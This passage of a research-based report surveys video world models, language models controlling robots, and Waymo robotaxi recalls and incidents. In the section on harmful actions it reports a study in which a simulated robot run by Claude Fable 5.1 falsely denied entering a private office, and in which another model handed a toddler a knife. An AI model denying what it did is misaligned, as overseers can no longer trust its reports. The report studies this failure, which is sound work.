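| Seedance 2.0 | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Kling 3.0 | 99% | 99% | 85% | 85% |
| MiniMax H3 | 99% | 98% | 83% | 83% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 87% | 88% | 60% | 59% |
| Cosmos 3 | 89% | 72% | 58% | 57% |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 29% | 15% | 9% | 8% |

All 13 models did worst on the last two criteria. A video fails the first of these if, for example, an object rises while the gripper holds empty space, and the second if an object hovers or falls at the wrong speed. The best six models also had their worst results on views from a wrist camera, which several VLAs relied on when researchers blacked out the main camera.

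The judge agreed with people on only 74% of ratings overall, and on fewer for contact (70%) and for support and motion (66%). Guessing would be right about half the time. If the judge reports too many errors on those two criteria, every model will look weak on them.

Human labels avoid that problem. In *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), two people independently checked 761 videos from five models for five kinds of error, then discussed their disagreements. The first three models in the table are built for robots and other machines, and the last two for video in general.

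| Model | Object moves without contact | Object appears, vanishes or is duplicated | Object passes through a solid | Robot's parts bend or stretch | Object changes shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 20% | 13% | 11% | 74% | 24% |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 37% | 14% | 15% | 75% | 33% |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 43% | 16% | 11% | 92% | 29% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 45% | 30% | 22% | 56% | 47% |
| Wan2.2 5B | 81% | 56% | 53% | 82% | 58% |

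The average of the five rates ranges from 28% for Cosmos3 Nano to 66% for Wan2.2 5B. The share of videos with at least one error is higher, since the robot's rigid parts changed shape in more than half of each model's videos. That error may not matter much to a planner, because a forearm can bend slightly without changing where the cup ends up, but a cup that moves before anything touches it is a more serious error.

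Error rates from the two tests cannot be compared directly, because the tasks, the definitions and possibly the model versions differed. Chu and colleagues' judge found contact errors in 42% of Cosmos 3's videos, while Yang and colleagues' human annotators found them in 20% of Cosmos3 Nano's. HunyuanVideo did better than Cosmos 3 in Chu and colleagues' test but worse than Cosmos3 Nano in Yang and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues also did not test the three models that did best in Chu and colleagues' test, so their error rates do not describe the best video models of late 2026.

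### When a robot copies the video

Another way to test a generated video is to have a robot carry out the movement it shows. *Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulator with 101 household tasks. Its software tracks the gripper and the object through the video, estimates their depth, works out when the gripper opens and closes, and turns the result into commands for a simulated arm.

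The best model, Seedance 2.0, succeeded 16.5% of the time. Some of the failures come from the conversion software. When the researchers put recordings of successful simulated robots through it, the arm succeeded only 60.4% of the time, or 98.1% with exact depths from the simulator. Seedance 2.0's success rate was therefore a little over a quarter of the 60.4% that the method allows without exact depths. In most failures, either the gripper closed without really holding the object or the arm's movement broke down. On tasks with several stages, such as opening a drawer before taking something out, only Kling 3.0 ever succeeded.

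Training on more robot video did not fix this. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned one model, Wan 2.2, on recordings from the same simulator. Its videos looked more like real robot footage, but its success rate rose from 4.4% to 4.9% after 2,000 training steps and fell back to 4.4% after 7,000.

They also asked two AI models to rate how physically plausible the videos were, and found that the ratings had almost no correlation with success (−0.03). They conclude that visual quality is a poor guide to whether a robot can carry out a movement. But across the same 11 set-ups, the average plausibility scores they collected from four people correlated with success at about 0.64. The AI raters gave their highest plausibility score to LTX 2.3, which people rated lowest and which had the lowest success rate. Eleven set-ups are too few for a precise estimate, but the near-zero correlation may be due more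 to the AI raters than to limits on what a video can show.

### Choosing actions by their predicted results

A planner needs the video to depend correctly on the action. A model that always shows the cup arriving safely in the crate may produce plausible videos but is useless for choosing between grasps. *MiraBench* (2026) tests this property in 12 set-ups of robot video models, using more than 16,000 human judgments. Optimism bias, in which a model shows an action working when it would fail, was widespread. Larger models did not reliably follow actions better, and visual quality was again a poor sign of accuracy.

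A video model that overpredicts success does the most harm in difficult situations, where few grasps work. Suppose a model shows success for every grasp that would work, but also for 30% of those that would fail. If half of the grasps work, a grasp that succeeds in the video has a 77% chance of succeeding on the belt (0.5 / 0.65). If the cup is wedged and only one grasp in ten works, the chance drops to 27% (0.1 / 0.37). Searching through more grasps does not help, because the search also finds more of the model's mistakes, as RL does in a simulator.

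A robot can predict only a short way ahead and then take a new image, so that an early error about contact does not carry over into the rest of the plan.

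## General-purpose AI models in charge of robots

General-purpose AI models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini have trained on text and images from almost every subject, a much broader range than taxi routes or robot videos. From a photograph of an upside-down cup, such a model can usually work out that the rim is at the bottom. To pick the cup up, it also has to judge how far away the cup is, keep track of what it has already done, and choose a movement before the cup moves. Its success depends heavily on the interface, meaning the measurements it receives and the commands it can send, so the same model can fail with one interface and succeed with another.

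### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from five companies on simulated machines, including a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the results in July 2026. The researchers connected the models to the machines in four ways.

| Interface | What the model produces | Example on the belt |
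|---|---|---|
| Direct control | One motor or gripper command at a time | "Move the gripper 3 centimetres left" |
| Written code | A program that turns sensor readings into commands | A program that finds each cup and steers the gripper to it |
| Supervising a policy | Instructions to a trained policy, or corrections to its commands | "Pick up the white cup" |
| Training a policy | The reward and settings for RL | One point for each cup in the crate |

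Under direct control, the robot waits for the model before every movement. With written code or a trained policy, a much faster program issues the commands, and the model does most of its work beforehand or intervenes only occasionally. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* gives an early example of supervision, Google's 2022 SayCan system. SayCan's language model split a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, like fetching a rag, and other software carried them out. In the 2025 Butter-Bench test, language models steered a household robot through the parts of a butter delivery. *LLM robots can't pass butter* reports that people using the same interface generally did much better.

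### Judging distance from an image

Berman and colleagues gave the models direct control of a robot arm in kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on a stove. After every movement, the model received images of the scene and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but not the objects' coordinates, and then output the hand's next movement. Success rates over 200 attempts ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scoring highest. VLAs trained on demonstrations of the LIBERO tasks succeed more than 90% of the time.

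The researchers then gave the models a cursor, a small red X on the image from the gripper's camera. A model could move the X to any point and look up which object was there and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50), and every other model also improved.

Depth maps, which show distance as colour, made little difference, although they contain much the same information as the cursor's readings. The models apparently had trouble reading exact distances from a picture, and the cursor supplied them as numbers. The simulator's numbers are exact, but a real depth camera would add noise. Even with the cursor, Mythos Preview failed two-thirds of the time, so judging distance was not its only problem.

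In another experiment, Berman and colleagues tested how much the models got from images by replacing the images with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1, the model that had been best at answering questions about images. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions than with the images. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, which suggests they had been using details that the descriptions left out.

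Even occasional misreadings matter, because the model has to interpret a new image after every movement. If it locates the cup correctly in 97% of images, and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of getting through 20 images without an error. Checking a second image could correct some of these errors if the robot has time, but it would not help with a scene that the model misreads every time.

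Practice can make up for much of the weakness in direct control. After RL in simulation, Tang and colleagues' reasoning model succeeded in 74.4% of attempts on standard LIBERO. The models in Berman and colleagues' test had no such practice. Their low scores show that general training provides little of this skill, but don't rule out that a general-purpose model could learn it.

### Knowing when to overrule a trained policy

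Success rates rose sharply when the models supervised MolmoAct, a VLA, on the same kitchen tasks. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Even with this setup, every model did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, because it often replaced movements that would have worked.

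A supervisor should be more useful on tasks the policy can't do alone. Berman and colleagues created three new tasks in which MolmoAct always failed on its own, and gave each supervising model 36 attempts. Only Mythos Preview completed a significant share. Opus 4 and 4.1 followed MolmoAct about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, even though its proposals were usually wrong. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed it much less but rarely found a movement that worked.

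Whether a supervisor is worth having therefore depends on how often the robot encounters something unfamiliar. Suppose a VLA picks up 95% of ordinary cups and no unfamiliar ones, and adding a supervisor changes these rates to 80% and 20%. The robot then picks up 15 fewer of every 100 ordinary cups and 20 more of every 100 unfamiliar ones, so the total rises only if more than about 43% of the cups are unfamiliar. A supervisor that stepped in only for unfamiliar cups would always help, but it would have to recognise them.

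### Losing track of position

To test navigation, Berman and colleagues connected the models to a four-legged robot with a trained policy that controlled its walking. Each model chose only the speed and direction, using images from a forward-facing camera. Mythos Preview again scored highest, with 54 out of 100 over eleven simulated tasks, including mazes, searches and a return to the starting point from memory.

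As with the arm, a single number, here the robot's compass heading in degrees, helped more than most extra pictures. It improved the score of every model tested with it. A camera view from behind the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

The researchers also had models steer a real robot of the same kind, a Unitree Go2, around a loop of office corridors using only its camera. None of them completed the loop, whatever software or visual aids they had. Some passed the opening to a corridor without turning. Others reported that the robot had turned into a corridor when it had not, and then turned again or went the wrong way. A model that overshot a turn usually ended up heading back the way it had come.

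These failures involve both perception and memory. A single image of a corridor may match several places in an office, so the model also needs a record of the robot's earlier turns. If one recorded turn is wrong, each later image can seem to confirm the wrong location. The taxi models had a similar problem on long routes, even though they were given every turn correctly.

Memory mattered less for the arm. When Berman and colleagues kept only the images and commands from the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some weaker models improved. A gripper's next movement depends mostly on where the gripper and the object are now, and both are usually in view.

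The models could memorise a short route with practice. In one task, they received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to send all the walking commands at once, without a camera. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run, and other models needed several. On a longer, harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after 20 practice runs. Without images, a model can't correct a small error in an early turn, and the robot moves further off course with every step.

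Two accidents on the real robot had more to do with interpreting the scene. In one, the researchers placed the robot with its back to a table marked with a large blue X and told the model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to walk to the table. The table was reflected in a glass door, and the robot headed for the door until someone stopped it. The image was ambiguous because the same patch could show a table or its reflection, and the robot could have resolved the ambiguity by turning around.

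In the other accident, a model used a crosshair in the middle of the camera image to decide whether the way was clear. The crosshair marked the camera's direction but did not show the robot's width. The model described a small bin as safely out of the way because it appeared to the left of the crosshair, but the bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

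### Seconds between commands

Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot by direct control takes about 83 commands a second. Models that answered without extra reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. A one-metre pole that starts 2 degrees from upright falls over in about a second and a half, but even the fastest of these models would send a command only every 2.5 seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while a model computed its answer, so their balancing results show what the models could do if they were much faster.

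Even so, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Opus 4.6 kept the four-legged robot balanced by controlling it directly but could not make it stand up. Writing code worked better. Several models wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted. Once written, a program can run without waiting for the model. But Opus 4.6 never got the robot to stand when the researchers varied its starting position to include lying on its back.

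The researchers did not pause the simulator for the arm, since a plate on a counter stays where it is. At these rates, a cup on the example belt would move 50 to 100 centimetres between commands. With a high level of reasoning, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds to answer, during which the cup would move 3 to 12 metres. Reasoning made little difference to most results, although it improved Mythos Preview's navigation.

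OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much better at controlling robots directly than earlier models, but it still pauses for seconds between movements. Roboticists interviewed by Understanding Robots disagree about whether a single large model could control a robot by itself. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks that one could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton points out that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need a small model of its own in case its internet connection failed.

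Better control software can remove much of the waiting without a new model. Laurente-Ticong describes a test by Robocurve in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original software, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. New tools then let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, with the same limit on calls to the model. It succeeded in all 10 attempts, the median time fell to 4 minutes, and the average computing cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72.

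Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that 90% success in 70 attempts is compatible with a true rate from 80.5% to 95.9%. By the same method, ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. The improvement from five successes to ten is still unlikely to be chance, and it shows that the interface had caused many of the failures. Commands sent in groups have the same drawback as a VLA's action chunks, because the later ones rely on an older image. This did no harm here because the bottles stood still, but a cup on the belt would have travelled 16 metres in the 80 seconds spent on each bottle.

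A language model can also finish writing a robot's control code before the robot starts its task. *Robotics Harness Optimization* describes an earlier system in which the model kept rewriting the code during the task, with up to 66 model calls per attempt. That system had a success rate of 68.29%, but only 24% without the repeated corrections. The paper's newer method makes the corrections during a training phase and then freezes the code, and its success rate was 70.0%. Frozen code is fast and engineers can inspect it, but it can respond only to problems it already has instructions for, so it loses some of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model attractive.

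Models have become very good at this kind of preparation. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reported that Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at a set of tasks with a robot dog. The team members were Anthropic employees without robotics expertise, who had done the tasks less than a year earlier. Opus 4.1, the company's best model at that time, could not do them alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

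The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, a project in which coding models trained policies on eight real two-armed robots. The models wrote the tests for success, chose training methods, edited the code and shared what worked. The resulting policies succeeded up to 99% of the time on tasks such as sorting pins and cutting a cable tie. But when three coding models each worked on pushing a T-shaped block into place, all three solved the task in simulation and only one solved it on the real robot.

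### Walking, grasping and laundry

By November 2026, newer models could do much more with a whole robot body. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine models on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. For each task, the model had five practice attempts and could keep its notes and code. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a different room, lighting and layout. Complete success earned 100 points, and partial progress earned fewer.

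| Model | Score | Complete successes in 100 attempts | Average points for other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 | 22 |

The last column follows from the other two. The three models earned similar credit when they failed, so Astra's lead comes from finishing more tasks.

In every attempt, all nine models crossed a warehouse without moving a package. Astra also succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

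The models' main difficulty was grasping. According to Laurente-Ticong, whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. The models also controlled walking and grasping through different interfaces. The balance controller handled the fast corrections that walking needs, but the models had to work out how to close three fingers round a plate or a shirt. Better grasping software might therefore raise the scores considerably, as the new tools did for Astra's bottles. Cloth would still be hard to grasp because it changes shape whenever the hand touches it.

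Astra's perfect conveyor score does not show that it could clear the example belt, because the test measured the part's final fit, not how many parts the robot could handle in an hour. The humanoid also spent only a small fraction of each session moving.

### From single tasks to whole jobs

Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November 2026, tests whether AI models can do complete jobs, such as making a latte or scanning a customer's shopping, when given an order but no list of steps. According to Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), nine models attempted 16 jobs in simulated workplaces, first controlling two free-floating grippers and a movable camera, then a two-armed robot on wheels. With the grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. No model completed any job with the robot.

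The scenes and jobs were the same in both versions, so most of the difference must come from the body. A floating gripper can approach a cup from any side, but a robot has to find joint angles that put its hand there without its elbow hitting the coffee machine, and it may have to move its base first. A model may understand how to make coffee and still be unable to solve this geometry. Zero successes from nine models leave little doubt that the task is very hard at present, though some of them may be able to do it occasionally. Each model had only one attempt per job, and one with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 16 jobs about 19% of the time.

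The models did better on 80 single tasks that each started from a correctly prepared scene. Opus 5.5 completed 39 of them, and Fable 5.2 completed 46, according to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. Sina Tech attributes the worse results on whole jobs to compounding error. If the model packs the ground coffee too loosely or puts the cup down crooked, the next step starts from that mistake.

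The totals are not good evidence of that, though it surely happens. If the 80 single tasks are the stages of the 16 jobs, each job has five stages on average. A model that succeeded at 57.5% of stages independently would finish about 6% of jobs (0.575⁵), or one of the 16. Fable 5.2 finished five. Its failures probably clustered in certain jobs, and it could also check its work and correct mistakes during a job.

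In whole jobs, Fable 5.2 spent 38% of its requests on writing code and handling files, including code to make images clearer. Astra and two other models wrote no code and spent 83% to 87% of their requests on movements. This may help explain why Astra came behind Fable in these jobs, though it led when every model had to write code for the humanoid. But Fable's approach took about five hours per job and 54 million tokens (word fragments) of input.

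The exam's designers also checked their simulator against a real two-armed robot. They had GPT-6 Astra write programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag, tuned the programs in simulation and ran them unchanged on the robot. The robot succeeded 85.6% of the time overall, and its success rate on each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. That is a good match for short tasks, but a gap of this size at every stage of a long job would matter more.

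LADDER, a test by NVIDIA and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, varies the number of actions a robot must carry out in a row. The best general-purpose models succeed in about a third of attempts at eight to ten actions, according to Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform*. If the actions were independent, that would mean a success rate of 87% to 90% per action. One leading model built specifically for robots can move a single object but almost never completes five or more actions.

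General-purpose models do not lead at everything, though. GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked above specialised models such as π0.5 on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra excelled at tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths. A few more precision tasks could have put another model first, so the ranking is little help in judging which model would suit the example belt, where the cups are all alike and the margin is 2 centimetres.

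### Speed and reliability at work

A company that buys a robot needs to know how much work it gets done and how often someone has to intervene. PhAIL, Arkhangelskiy's test of vision-language-action models (VLAs) on a real arm, measures units per hour and the mean time between failures (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). According to *Introducing PhAIL*, the person who sets out the objects doesn't know which model is running, so they can't favour one.

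Epoch AI, a research organisation, says robots are generally 3 to 10 times slower than people. The best VLA in Arkhangelskiy's test falls within that range, at about seven times slower. Epoch AI argues that long working hours can compensate, but a robot that is seven times slower and runs 20 hours a day does only as much as a person does in just under three hours. To match a person's eight-hour shift in those 20 hours, it could be at most 2.5 times slower. Slowness matters less in a home, where a robot can spend all afternoon on the washing-up while its owner is out.

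Working long hours also requires a robot to run for long stretches without help. If it needs rescuing every ten minutes, a person has to stay nearby for all 20 hours. On a moving belt, long hours do not compensate for slow work, because the arm cannot reach a cup that has already passed it.

### Good answers and harmful actions

The same weaknesses can make a well-behaved model dangerous. In December 2026, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al.) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always responded helpfully, honestly and safely to text descriptions of the situations, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

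Bhamidipaty and colleagues explain that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. A text description that mentions a toddler and a knife gives the model the two facts that matter. A robot's camera image contains those facts among hundreds of others, and the model has to detect both and connect them while carrying out a task. If it doesn't identify the person as a toddler, a rule against giving knives to toddlers won't stop it from handing over the knife.

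Perception errors do not explain every result. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. Misreading the scene or losing its position could explain why the robot went in, and some uncertainty afterwards, but an honest answer would still have admitted that it might have entered. The denial is a failure of honesty, and the same model was nearly always honest about such situations in text.

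The researchers designed the simulations to bring out failures, so the 30% and 62% rates don't estimate how often robots would do this in real homes. The results do show that a model's good record in conversation is weak evidence that it will behave safely in a robot. Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model alone can underestimate the harm it could do, because a model that can hardly move a robot arm by itself may do a great deal once someone connects it to a competent policy.

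*Evaluating Safety-Conscious Planning of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) helps to locate the source of such failures. The researchers add a hazard to a simulated household scene, ask one copy of a model to identify it, and have another copy plan a task that requires dealing with the hazard first. If the first copy misses the hazard, the problem lies in perception. If the first copy identifies the hazard but the second copy's plan doesn't deal with it, better cameras will not fix the problem.

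## Rare events on the road and recognising the unfamiliar

Driverless cars are the largest deployment of learned perception and planning, so they provide the best evidence of how such systems behave in rare situations. Most of that evidence comes from Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs robotaxis in several American cities. Its cars crash much less often than human drivers do, but they have driven into closed freeway lanes, passed stopped school buses and blocked an ambulance.

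In a December 2025 account of its technology, Waymo describes neural networks that combine data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), predict what other road users will do and propose a path. A separate layer of software checks the path before the car follows it. People decide where and in what weather the cars may drive, and remote staff answer queries the cars send in uncertain situations. Most of Waymo's safety filings describe what a car did but not whether a learned network or a hand-written rule was at fault.

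### A strong average

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported in November. By Waymo's count, there were 841 fewer injury crashes and 55 (95%) fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026, and about 3 serious ones instead of 58.

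Waymo did this analysis itself, but it counted every crash regardless of fault. An earlier version in its *From the road* (2026) found the same 82% over 220 million miles. The results are consistent with an outside review, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), for which a reporter read the reports of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. In only one did a moving Waymo hit someone and plausibly share the blame. That car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour.

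The average hides rare situations, as it did with the robot arm in low sun. The 185 injury crashes over 270 million miles work out to about 0.7 per million miles. Suppose a situation arises once in a million miles and the car causes an injury one time in ten. That would add 0.1 crashes per million miles, and the 82% reduction would become 79%. The car's record would still look excellent, although anyone who met it in that situation would have a one-in-ten chance of getting hurt. The figure also excludes dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash.

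### Closed lanes on the freeway

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones on six occasions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to the defect report Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition alone would not fix the second fault, since a car can detect a row of cones and still drive between them to avoid something it rates as more dangerous.

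A recall of driverless cars is usually a software update. The June update helped the cars recognise construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction zone. On 6 November, a car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo restricted where its cars could operate that day, but three more entered a work zone marked with cones on 9 November.

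The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November, the cars were still off freeways while the company worked on a permanent fix.

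There were thirteen incidents in the spring and eleven in the autumn, but these counts can't show whether the June update helped, because the filings don't give the number of closures the cars handled correctly. The update did not remove the problem. One likely reason is that a sign on a ramp, a line of cones and a row of slow police cars all mean the lane is shut but look nothing alike. Robot arms had a similar difficulty when practice with one moving camera did not carry over to another.

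### Cars that detected the hazard and drove on

Other recalls involved cars that had perceived the situation correctly. Waymo's cars are designed not to hold up buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. When a car had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, the new software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on past the children's crossing point. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links 12 traffic citations to this behaviour, and no collisions. The feature that kept cars out of the way of buses was older than the release, and became dangerous only when it began to receive different predictions.

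By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated every car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority. But most of the violations NHTSA has recorded happened later, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

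The flood recall is a simpler case. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and carried on. A human driver who was unsure about the depth would probably have stopped or turned round. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that kept the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, but did not change how they responded to deep water.

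A fourth case involved memory. In May 2026, a police officer was directing traffic by hand at an intersection. The car recognised the officer's stop signal and obeyed it. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer, and once the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on and hit another vehicle that had been out of its view. Tiền Phong reports that the software did not reliably retain an officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. In belief-state terms, the car treated a missing observation as if the state had changed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

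Waymo had earlier recalled 1,212 driving systems whose software could let a car hit chains and gates, according to NHTSA. Each of these repairs deals with one kind of scene, usually after cars have mishandled it on public roads.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

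Waymo's cars normally get quick answers to their requests. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explains that from about 5 p.m. requests far exceeded their usual volume, so answers came late and some cars stood still at dark intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

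*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how stationary Waymos hindered emergency services. One held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. Firefighters at the substation had to move a third car to make room for more crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

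Remote help is easy to staff when cars request it independently, but a power cut makes many cars request it at once. If each of the 829 cars normally sends one request every two hours, and each takes 30 seconds to answer, three or four remote workers can keep up. If dark signals lead every car to send a request every five minutes, the fleet needs 83 workers, even though the requests are no harder to answer and it is still reasonable for each car to wait.

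Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests from its cars about dead traffic signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer requests.

### How many miles it takes to show that a danger is rare

Suppose a car fails in a certain situation with probability p, and it has met that situation n times without failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

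(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 closures without a mistake, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that upper limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 closures without a mistake. If a car passes one closure per 10,000 miles of freeway driving, reaching that number takes 300 million freeway miles, more than Waymo's whole fleet had driven on all roads by June 2026.

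About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Because deaths are so rare, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. If there were one death, the fleet would have to drive about 395 million miles.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the system stays the same. Neither assumption holds well for a fleet of cars. When 829 cars meet the same power cut, their results are closer to one trial than to 829. The school-bus fault appeared with a new software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. Millions of earlier miles with correctly handled buses were evidence about the old software. Engineers can rerun recorded scenes on each new version, or simulate many more, but the simulator has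 to model the rare event correctly.

### Signs that a situation is unfamiliar

Testing can't cover every situation, so engineers also want a system to detect when an input is unlike its training data. One method is to train several models, for example five networks, on the same data from different random starting values and compare their outputs. Training leads the networks to agree closely on familiar inputs but doesn't force them to agree on unfamiliar ones. For an ordinary cup on the example belt, their estimates of its position might be 29.8, 29.9, 30.0, 30.1 and 30.2 centimetres, a standard deviation of 0.14. For a transparent cup, which was not in the training data, they might be 27, 30, 31, 34 and 38, a standard deviation of 3.7. An arm that pauses whenever the standard deviation exceeds 1 centimetre would pause for the transparent cup.

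Disagreement between the networks doesn't reveal errors they share. If all five have learned the same shortcut, such as swinging to where the crate usually stands, they will still agree after someone has moved it. Running five networks also takes more computing, which adds latency unless they run in parallel.

A second method measures how far an input lies from the training data. Raw pixels are a poor basis for this, so engineers usually take the list of numbers z that a network computes inside itself for each image. With μ as the average of these lists over the training images and Σ as their covariance, which describes how the numbers vary and move together, one common measure is

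d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

When the input is a single number instead of a list, d is its distance from the average in standard deviations. If image brightness averages 100 in training with a standard deviation of 10, a brightness of 150 gives a d of 5.

An image's distance from the training data is not a reliable measure of danger. New wallpaper can make an image very different from the training data without affecting the task; in LIBERO-Plus, changed backgrounds lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only about 5 percentage points. A miscalibrated arm is a problem that distance does not reveal at the start, because the first image is identical to the normal one. An alarm would also have added little to the information the car's software had on the flooded road, because the car had already detected the water.

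### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Both methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the alarm goes off. Conformal prediction is a way to choose it with a guarantee. The engineer runs n ordinary attempts that the detector did not train on, records the highest score s in each, and sorts them from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the score in position

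k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

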